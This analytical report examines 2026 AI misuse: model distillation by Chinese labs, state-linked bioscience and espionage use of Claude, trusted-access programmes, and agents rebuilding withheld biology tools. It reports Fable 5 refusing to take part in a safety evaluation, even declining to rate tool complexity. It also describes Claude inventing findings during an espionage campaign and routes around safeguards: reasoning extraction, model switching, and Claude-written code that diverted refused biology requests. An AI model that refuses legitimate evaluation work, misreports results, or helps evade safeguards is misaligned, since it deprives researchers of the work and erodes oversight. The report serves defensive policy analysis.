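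The advisory's account of Moonshot also raises questions. It lists gpt-oss-20b, which has open weights, so Moonshot needed no fraudulent account to use it. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Moonshot had only a few weeks to do this. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Z.ai. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or did not publish. Even so, the advisory is better evidence that the US government believes the general accusation than of which models' outputs were used to train which others.

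### The replies, and how much distillation contributed

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to questions sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation. Alibaba had not answered a request from the state-run *Global Times* when it covered an earlier accusation in June.

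China's Commerce Ministry said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese AI companies. Chinese officials took a somewhat softer line in private meetings with the US Commerce Department in July. A US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

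Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it (quoted in Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well. His complaint has some force, because American developers also trained their models on other people's work. Music Business Worldwide reports in *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* that several music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which the company defends as fair use. But Tian's complaint doesn't address the alleged fake identities and stolen keys.

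Claims about how much distillation helped Chinese models mostly come from people with a stake in the answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed. They called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design but, like the official, did not quantify its effect.

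Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, in which a developer refines a finished base model, and so mainly affects the smaller releases between flagship models. A new flagship needs a large pretraining run, which depends more on computing power. If he is right, distillation can partly explain how quickly Chinese developers improve a model, but it explains less about how they build one.

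A proper test would be to train the same student model twice, once with the harvested answers and once without, and compare the results, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with filtered data. Only the accused companies have both the student model and the answers. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested, but experiments on its own models can't show how much Qwen or Kimi gained.

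### Whether countermeasures reduced the harvest

Anthropic's counts rose sharply after it began publicising the campaigns. Its count for Moonshot went from 3.4 million exchanges in the February disclosure to 23 million in three months. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The September total for May to July overlaps with that period, but even if it includes all 28.8 million, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, an average of 2.2 million a day.

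Part of this increase may be earlier traffic that Anthropic missed in June and detected later. But the figures show no sign that bans and publicity reduced distillation traffic before August.

There is better evidence that stronger safeguards can protect a particular model. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distill hacking skills from Fable 5, found that the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and gave up. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, whose hacking abilities Fasano and colleagues compared to those of Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai still ended up with a strong hacking model, although nobody outside the company knows how much the two other models contributed to it.

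*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, quotes an unnamed person who said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly delayed GLM-5.5, Z.ai's next flagship model. Z.ai had planned to release it in November 2026, then hoped to release it by the end of the year, but new American limits on computing power threatened to push it into 2027. On this account, the safeguards explain part of a delay of about a month. The source may be well placed, but people at a company that has missed a deadline have a motive to blame someone else.

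The same Reuters story, as reported in etnet's *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施* (2026), says that safeguards slowed Moonshot too. As data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to get, Moonshot reportedly began to distil Google's and Meta's instead. Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) also describes this shift. Distillers, too, can switch to easier targets when one company strengthens its defences.

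The main argument for sharing information between companies is that an actor blocked by one can turn to another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to exchange information about distillation attempts, although Anthropic says antitrust rules limit what American laboratories can tell each other. If Moonshot did turn to Google's models, the agreement had not yet prevented such a switch. Sharing could also cause an honest customer whom one company wrongly flags to lose access to several services at once.

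Step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for training a student model, so Claude now hides its full reasoning and gives a summary, to make each harvested answer less valuable. Distillers have still recovered some of the full reasoning. One company tried more than 12,000 different requests to extract it. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company used the few successful ones in a larger campaign. OpenAI has also disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. With Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning.

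These changes also deprive honest developers of some of the detail that helps them find out why a model made a mistake. Some developers also edit a conversation's history for legitimate reasons, such as to shorten it or correct an instruction. Anthropic says it designs its countermeasures to avoid degrading the service for legitimate customers, but gives no measurements of how well it succeeds.

Altering answers poses a greater risk to users flagged by mistake. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggestions, including limiting the depth of reasoning, varying the style of correct answers, and sending suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic offers evidence that such changes have made a student model worse. The agencies also warn in the advisory that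 Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider has 10 million honest accounts and its detector wrongly flags one in 1,000. Even if the detector caught all 3,500 accounts in a campaign like Alibaba's, it would also flag 10,000 honest ones, so about three in four flagged accounts would be innocent. A wrongly banned customer can complain, but one who is silently given worse answers may keep relying on them, so it would be safer to reserve degraded answers for accounts that the provider has investigated individually.

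An identity check lets honest customers clear themselves of suspicion, and it is one of the few measures that make each replacement account harder to obtain. It mostly inconveniences customers who value their anonymity or lack the right documents, and a check at sign-up can't stop a verified customer from later selling their conversations to a distiller.

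## Case reports of state-linked users in biology and cyber operations

The September 2026 report in which Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation also describes people who wanted Claude's answers for their own projects. Some were biologists in state-supported research programmes, and others were hackers who appear to work for governments. Red-team tests can't show how such people behave when a safeguard stops them, because testers stop when the test ends, while a scientist with a grant deadline or a hacker under orders has reasons to keep trying.

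A case report from reliable investigators shows that something happened, but not how often. If investigators notice half of all such projects, each case they find represents two, but if they notice one in 50, it represents 50. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases to publish, so they aren't typical even of the misuse it detected.

The users Anthropic missed were probably more careful than the ones it caught. The platform that resold Claude to virologists hid its customers' conversations, and Anthropic discovered the platform only after a request apparently arrived by another path. Anthropic could follow the developers' work because they used separate accounts for their own programming.

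Anthropic came closest to a count when it searched 30 days of activity it associated with "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic doesn't say how many had such potential or how it tied accounts to institutions. The figure is best read as a minimum, because the search could cover only accounts the company had linked to a state and conversations it could read.

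### Five biological cases

Anthropic describes five biological cases without naming the scientists, their institutes or their countries, and it does not allege that any of the scientists intended harm. The table shows what Anthropic's safety measures did in each case.

| Research subject | What the biological classifier did | What Claude contributed | What Anthropic did about the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
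| Chikungunya virus | Blocked all requests about the grant application | Later, editing of research documents | Banned them in May 2026, but the operator returned within days |
| Bird flu | Kept the researcher off the stronger models | Study planning and data analysis by weak models | Banned them |
| Orthopoxviruses | Did not block the work | A complete grant application in about an hour | Banned them |
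| Venoms | Let most of the work through | A catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them | Banned them in May 2026 for use from an unsupported region |
| Bacterial and viral toxins | Let most of the work through | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports | Banned them in May 2026 for use from an unsupported region |

The case began when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic therefore investigated, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange.

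The investigation led to the resale platform, which served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Its developer treated Claude's refusals as a nuisance for customers and had the platform send another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Within weeks of the May ban, the operator resumed development, using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The developer added an automatic test to make sure sensitive biology questions never reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer described it as a remedy for excessive refusals.

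The classifier worked as intended, and the virologists presumably got their answers from another model. How much this hindered them depends on how much worse that model's answers were, which Anthropic doesn't report and may not know. The scientists also kept their access to Claude through business partners whose conversations Anthropic doesn't store. Claude later edited documents about the chikungunya research, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. Anthropic infers from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

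In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks for a project on how a highly pathogenic strain adapts to mammals. The research group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic's classifiers block work on making such viruses more dangerous, but only on its stronger models, so every exchange took place on two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that the uplift was limited and mainly "clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design".

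Claude's help seems to have been more than clerical. According to Anthropic, Claude drew on the scientific literature, helped design studies and interpret data, and helped decide which experiments should come first. The researcher evidently found this worth several weeks of effort. But Anthropic's tests had found these models unable to do expert-level biology, so they plausibly contributed little that the researcher couldn't have done alone. Confining someone to weak models works only as long as the lightly guarded models really are weak, and it doesn't prevent them from trying another company's models.

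In the orthopoxvirus case, a customer of a proxy reseller used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to draft an application for a state-associated laboratory, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. Orthopoxviruses include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. The applicants said they had high-containment facilities and planned to work with live viruses. The classifier didn't intervene because the application focused on weakening the virus. But knowing how a gene helps a virus evade immunity is equally useful for preserving or strengthening that ability.

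Drafting an application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of time, but scientists still have to grow viruses and run animal experiments. In this case, a strong model did intellectual work for a state-associated laboratory under an identity that Anthropic couldn't check. It is unclear whether the resulting research was better than what the scientists would have proposed by themselves.

The venom and toxin researchers met the least resistance. One wanted new painkillers and antidepressants, but this researcher's catalogue also included paralysis-causing molecules derived from export-controlled toxins. The other redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and had Claude write quarterly progress reports that deliberately obscured which bacterial toxin and viral protein the work involved. The researcher had to tell Claude what the reports left out, so Anthropic learned more about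 the project than the reports disclosed.

Anthropic banned both accounts for getting around its regional restrictions. The biology work alone might not have been enough for a ban, so a scientist in a permitted country could perhaps have done the same work without losing access.

### Whether the research was dangerous

In Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic says of the virologists' chikungunya project, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." He still considers gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning.

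According to Volz, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic does not claim that much, and the published cases do not establish it.

Some academics are much less worried. The virologist Kristian Andersen told the journal *Science* that many of the experiments, perhaps all, are basic biological research, according to the Greek Dnews article *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. He argues that scientists often study mutations that have already appeared in nature to learn how a virus spreads or causes disease. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, said that nobody can tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications,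 their institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme.

In *Anthropic Park 2*, an essay on these reactions, Wain-Hobson objects that the interviewed experts ignored that the researchers tried to hide their identities, which he thinks conscientious scientists wouldn't do. But Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in these countries, so even a cancer researcher there would have to hide their identity to use it. If nearly all users in a region do this, concealment hardly helps to separate dangerous projects from harmless ones. The vague progress reports are somewhat stronger evidence, because the researcher was also hiding the subject of the work, though this could be ordinary secrecy about unpublished results.

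The concealment is more useful as evidence about access. Anthropic interprets the cases as a sign that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls to use Claude for significant dual-use work, and says it does not see them as a sign of an imminent attack. The evidence supports this narrower claim about evasion fairly well.

### Why the classifiers look for novices

Anthropic's biological classifier did not block the venom and toxin work because the company had focused it on novices and known weapons. That choice is easier to understand given that a classifier has to classify requests mostly by their text.

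A novice trying to copy a known weapon needs information about a short list of agents, and may say openly what they want. Relatively few people have a legitimate reason to ask for this information, so an AI developer can block most of these requests without disturbing many honest users. Experts working on a new toxin ask about protein structure, drug targets and statistics, as thousands of pharmaceutical researchers do. Developers can't list the toxin in advance because it doesn't exist yet. If a vaccine developer and a weapons developer would word a question identically, no classifier can tell them apart by the question alone.

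The expert's intent might show in the pattern of a whole project or in facts about the user. Anthropic's suspicions in the chikungunya case rested partly on the military institute, which a classifier that judges only the science would have ignored. But an expert can keep most such facts out of the conversation, and a request that names no institution looks the same whether it comes from a hospital or an army laboratory.

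One alternative is to block more requests, as Anthropic did when it restricted a wide range of dual-use biological questions with Fable 5. It found no biological misuse on Fable or Mythos models. This is only weak evidence that the stricter safeguards work, because Fable 5 came out in June 2026, after Anthropic had discovered or banned most of the accounts in these cases, and because Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. The restrictions also affect legitimate biologists, who far outnumber those misusing the models. Anthropic now considers it necessary to keep enough records to recognise misuse, in addition to trusted-user programmes.

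The focus on novices comes from Anthropic's safety policy. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes the threshold behind the stronger protections that Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution, without having established that Opus 4 could give such help.

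Anthropic has since separated its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from its threshold for novel ones (CB-2). In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports their safety tests, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, even though it expected the model without safeguards to give well-resourced actors significant uplift.

These two judgements are compatible if Mythos 5 can save an expert team a great deal of work without enabling it to create a new kind of weapon. There is also a gap between the thresholds, because state virologists who want to alter a known pathogen aren't novices, and what they make may not count as novel. A model could help them considerably while remaining below the novel-weapons threshold, and a classifier designed to detect novices might not flag it.

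### What a model adds to an expert's work

Biologists know more about what AI does for beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices doing practical laboratory work, which they call the largest public trial of its kind. They registered their plan in advance and had independent assessors judge the results. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and either had at most ten participants or were short.

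Such a trial tests whether people can put a model's help to use in the laboratory, which written tests can't measure. By 2025 leading models were beating experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but a person at the bench has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand. The novices' results can't be used to estimate how much a model would help a virologist, who already has most of these skills. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which Anthropic, too, considered well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic no longer gives that assurance for current models.

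A trial with experts would need a different measure of success. Many beginners fail at laboratory tasks, so a researcher can count how many more succeed with a model's help, but most experts would succeed without it. A model might instead save them a few weeks or help them choose one promising experiment over three poor ones, and a trial would have to follow whole projects to detect this. An organiser would also hesitate to run such a trial on the projects that matter most for security.

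Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur whom Wain-Hobson quotes, hasn't seen a case from Anthropic that scientists couldn't have managed without AI. But he thinks AI makes the protocols accessible to more people, and that the risk that it will find entirely new ways to make a pathogen more virulent is very real. Outsiders can't tell from published cases whether a model has already suggested something that a state's experts would have missed, because they don't know what those experts would have thought of.

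### Two espionage campaigns

In cyber operations, Claude often did the work itself, so investigators could observe its contribution more directly. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

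The group built a system that divided each operation into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and later decided whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

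If people really supplied only 10 to 20 percent of the effort, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The actual gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's claims. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery.

Claude's refusal training failed to prevent the campaign because the operators misrepresented the purpose of the work. Anthropic eventually detected the activity from its volume and persistence, but some victims had already lost data by then. Over the following ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified the victims and authorities.

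The September 2026 report describes a second campaign, in which a Russian-speaking operator and associates spied on more than 20 organisations, mainly Ukrainian and European government bodies, defence organisations and drone manufacturers. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name for hackers associated with Russian intelligence. The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

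When security products began to recognise the group's malicious software, AI agents rebuilt it until they no longer did. This weakens a defence that used to be expensive for spies. Suppose defenders take D days on average to recognise a malicious program, and the attacker takes R days to replace it. The share of time in which the attacker has a working program is then:

working share = D / (D + R)

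If defenders take 30 days to recognise a program and the attacker takes 30 days to replace it (invented figures), the attacker can operate half the time. If AI cuts the replacement time to one day, that rises to 97 percent, and defenders would have to recognise each new version within a day to bring it back to half. The formula covers only defences that look for particular programs. Defenders can notice a strange login or an unusual transfer of data without having seen the program before. Anthropic says only that capable attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory".

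Outside evidence supports part of Anthropic's account. The group reached some of its targets through compromised hotel guest Wi-Fi systems, a method Microsoft's investigators had described in a July 2026 report. But the claims about how much of the work AI did come from Anthropic's own records.

### Whether AI has closed the gap between states and individuals

Anthropic concludes from its cyber cases that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals, and that the main difference between them is now what they want. Its best example of an individual is a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 political parties, media organisations and related bodies in spring 2026, and got into the internal systems of at least 14. The activist also built a search engine for looking up a political movement's members by name, and filled it with tens of millions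 of stolen records.

One person would have struggled to do all this by hand, so the case is good evidence that AI can replace a lot of skilled labour. It is weaker evidence about the gap, because the number of victims is a poor measure of an attacker's ability unless the victims are similarly well defended. The activist got into a third of the targets and the Chinese group got into a handful out of about 30, but a political party's website is usually easier to enter than a ministry or a large technology company.

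In another of Anthropic's cases, two undergraduates at a Chinese university worked with others to target around fifty organisations and ran an automated search for unknown software flaws. One of the two had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The people who gain most from AI may still be those who know how to direct it. Anthropic's report would not include amateurs who got nowhere with Claude's help.

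AI also helps states. If it makes everybody ten times as productive, one hacker does the work of ten and an agency's team of 100 does the work of 1,000, so the agency still does 100 times as much. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit that shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The gap narrows only where AI gives individuals something that states already had, such as knowledge of many different computer systems. A lone hacker can't employ a specialist for each system, as a state can.

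States still have resources that a model doesn't provide. The Russian-linked group knew which drone suppliers mattered to its side in a war, had tools for breaking into phones, and had compromised at least three companies that run hotel networks. It spent several days analyzing the design of a stolen drone vision system, which would be useless to most criminals. The Chinese group apparently passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions so they could continue spying. Individuals rarely have colleagues who can take over their work or a government that protects them from arrest.

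The Next Web reports that one consultant used Claude as his engineering workforce to build a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards, and that Anthropic believes he worked with the country's intelligence service. AI could replace a team of programmers, but the system also relied on data from all three national phone operators, which an ordinary programmer couldn't have obtained. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't shut it down.

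Anthropic's claim therefore holds up best for labour and routine technical knowledge. That may be what matters to an ordinary business, because an attacker needs only enough skill to break into it. But the evidence gives no reason to think that individuals now threaten a ministry as much as a foreign state that wants to watch it for years.

Reports about other companies' models mostly describe more modest uses, such as help with research. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* summarises an overview by the security company TrendAI, which combines its own research with published investigations. An Iranian-linked group used Google's Gemini to find email addresses, research people and invent reasons to contact them. Another, which US authorities link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT about industrial control equipment and electricity contractors in Jordan. The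 overview also includes the Russian campaign, but takes its account from Anthropic, so it isn't independent confirmation. TrendAI adds that the evidence doesn't show Russian hacking campaigns running without human supervision.

Each provider sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own models. LBC describes an intrusion in which a hacker used an American AI service to steal passwords and move through a victim's network. When the service stopped working reliably, the hacker switched to a Chinese one and continued the attack. To the American company, the hacker's departure might have looked like a successful disruption. The researchers couldn't identify who was behind the attack.

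## Restricted release: verified users and the rebuilding of withheld tools

Anthropic and OpenAI now use restricted release, which limits access to verified users, for their models' strongest hacking abilities and for some work in biology. The reasoning is that a provider that knows who its users are can treat two people differently when they ask the same question, which a classifier that reads only the question can't do.

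### How the programmes work

Anthropic sells one model in two versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable is generally available, while only members of trusted-access programmes can use Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in TrustList's software directory, lists 9 November as the date of the newest version of Mythos, along with one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. At the end of November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector, as it announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

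The cybersecurity programme has three tiers, and a user's tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, but Anthropic reserves the other two, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, for organisations. It offers the top tier only directly, not through third-party platforms.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for hacking, for use in authorised security tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports how often each model in OpenAI's internal test completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits.

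| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

Joining Daybreak Blue therefore made almost no difference to these requests. In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a stronger specialised model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that it outperforms GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general flagship, on most hacking tasks, including tasks that Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI thus limits Astra's advanced cyber functions through refusals and keeps its best hacking abilities in a separate model. To use that model, a customer needs Daybreak Red membership, a further approval and multi-factor login, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026).

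OpenAI admits selected institutions to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* if they have a service agreement with the company, after considering their biosafety and security controls. Carter and Butchello (2026) also propose tiers of access for specialised biological models in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. They argue that controlled access also gives a provider a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool.

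Providers need records to oversee how their models are used, so customers who want Mythos-class models must let the provider retain their data, even if their other contracts forbid it. This closes the gap that the platform serving virologists had used. But it also means a security company must leave details of its clients' unfixed security flaws on another company's servers.

Finally, the provider can withdraw access. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to withdraw access to Mythos 5, and the company suspended its most advanced models, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*.

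### Whether knowing the user is enough

The case for restricted release depends on the assumptions that a provider can establish who a user is, that the user's identity is evidence of their purpose, and that the model's help doesn't reach anyone else. All three are less likely to hold for a state than for a lone amateur.

A provider that admits only vetted institutions is harder to fool than one that accepts anyone with a credit card. Someone who could open a thousand ordinary accounts might struggle to fake one laboratory with a biosafety committee and a record of publications. But a state can get access without faking an institution, by founding a real company or recruiting an employee of an approved one.

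An actor can also use a stolen identity. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates obtained their victim's API keys from the victim's software suppliers, so even a careful customer can lose its credentials through someone else's mistake. If the customer belongs to a trusted-access programme, the thief may get its privileges as well. Multi-factor login for people's accounts doesn't by itself protect an API key that a program uses.

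The number of users matters too. Suppose 3,000 people at approved organisations have access, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking it, through carelessness or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 95 percent

These figures are invented, but OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak.

Verifying a user's identity may reveal little about their purpose. The virologists in Anthropic's case reports appear to work at genuine institutions. A check would confirm that, but it could not establish what their government will do with the results of their research. In practice, a provider can exclude whole countries and admit institutions that its own legal system can hold to account. This probably reduces risk to the provider's country, but it separates users by allegiance more than by purpose. For example,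 a defence laboratory in a permitted country may pass the check more easily than a cancer researcher in an excluded one.

Once a verified user has an answer, the provider has little control over it. The user can sell an exploit or share a protocol. Retained records may later show where a leak came from, which should deter a company with a reputation to lose. They deter an intelligence service less, especially if it acts through an organisation it is willing to sacrifice.

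### The Mythos Preview leak

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of companies under Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The same day, a few outsiders who communicated through a private Discord channel gained access to the model through a contractor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report from later that month, adds that they had used the model continuously since gaining access, though not for cyberattacks, and could still use it.

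Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating and said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, but it did not confirm the details. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 approved companies probably had access. If Bloomberg's account is right, hobbyists kept access to one of the most closely guarded models of its time until journalists wrote about it, and an intelligence service with the same access would have had no reason to tell a journalist.

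The leak is a reason for caution about a more reassuring finding. Anthropic's September 2026 report mentions no attempt to distil the restricted Mythos models. If Anthropic would notice each attempt with probability d, and there were n independent attempts, the chance that it noticed none is:

(1 − d)^n

If Anthropic has a 30 percent chance of noticing each of three attempts, the chance that it misses all three is 34 percent. Its real chance of noticing each attempt may be higher, because Mythos has fewer users than its other models and the company can require records of what those users do. But a vetted security company might send millions of requests without raising suspicion, because it may look like a good customer.

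Another, simpler possible explanation for the absence of attempts is that few developers needed to distil Mythos. Anyone who wants general programming or reasoning skills can distil them from Fable, which is the same model, without passing any check. Mythos offers more only on the subjects where Fable's safeguards intervene. If that is why developers didn't try, the finding is weak evidence about whether verification would have stopped them.

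### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

Checking users protects a tool only if others can't build their own. Some developers of biological AI tools keep their code and trained weights private but publish a paper about the method. On 26 October 2026 UK AISI announced a test, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, of whether coding agents can re-create such tools from limited information. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes the test.

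The researchers chose three tools. ProteinMPNN, from 2022, proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into a given protein shape. RFdiffusion3, from 2025, generates new protein structures and is much more complex. The third, which the researchers don't name for commercial reasons, is a closed-source tool that designs drug-like molecules.

Each agent had 12 hours, one Nvidia A10 chip and no internet access. The researchers gave it training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. They scored the finished tool on one measure from the original paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score. Four agents each made three attempts at every combination of tool and paper version, for a total of 72 attempts. The table gives averages, except in the last column.

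| Agent | Molecule tool, full paper | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | RFdiffusion3, best of six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 101.0% | 109.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 82.1% | 90.5% | Did not build the tool |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 87.1% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 54.7% |

Muthupandiyan and colleagues think an agent that scored above 100 percent simply optimised harder for the one measure that counted towards its score, which doesn't mean it built a better tool.

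The molecule results are weak evidence, though they look the most alarming because that tool's code really is secret. The researchers left out the parts that improve a molecule for a purpose, so the agents rebuilt only the basic generator. The score measures whether the molecules are chemically valid, not whether they do anything useful.

ProteinMPNN was a harder task. For comparison, the researchers ran its official code for 12 hours on the same chip, and it reached 89 percent of the published performance. Opus 5 did better than this with only the abstract, so hiding the code would not have hindered this agent. Publishing less detail would not have hindered the agents much either, since the full paper raised the four agents' average score by only 7.7 points.

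ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years, though, so the agents may have remembered some of it. Another model that read the transcripts found clear or suggestive signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts. Exact copying was limited, and the highest average overlap with the original code was 6.3 percent, for Opus 5 working from the abstract. Nobody knows how well the agents would do with an equally complex tool whose code had never been public.

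No agent convincingly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost perfectly by returning known structures from a lookup table. In the two best attempts by Opus 5, at least 99 of the 100 proteins contained only helices and loops and lacked the sheets found in nearly all of the original tool's designs. But the official code scored zero under the same limits, so 12 hours on one chip may be too little, and the agents' failure doesn't show that an actor with more chips would fail.

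### Expertise bought as computing time

An attempt cost $21 on average, including the chip and the agent's fees, so all 72 cost about $1,500. By comparison, Muthupandiyan and colleagues note that dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, an earlier project to retrain the protein-structure model AlphaFold2 from scratch. An actor without such a team can now pay for repeated attempts and keep the best result:

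expected cost = price of one attempt / share of attempts that succeed

An agent's attempt to rebuild ProteinMPNN cost $19. If only one in 100 attempts succeeded, a working copy would cost $1,900 on average, and the $10,000 that RAND allows for an OC2 operation would buy about 520 attempts. Even with agents this unreliable, withholding the code would stop almost no one who can rent a chip from getting a working copy.

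The formula leaves out the cost of checking whether an attempt succeeded. The researchers gave the agents tools to score their own work, and a computer can check whether a molecule is valid. Someone who wanted a tool for a harmful purpose would eventually need a laboratory to test its designs, and a state institute already has one. The largest biological models would also cost far more to train than these three tools.

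Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused. It even declined to rate how complex the tools were. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen did not refuse.

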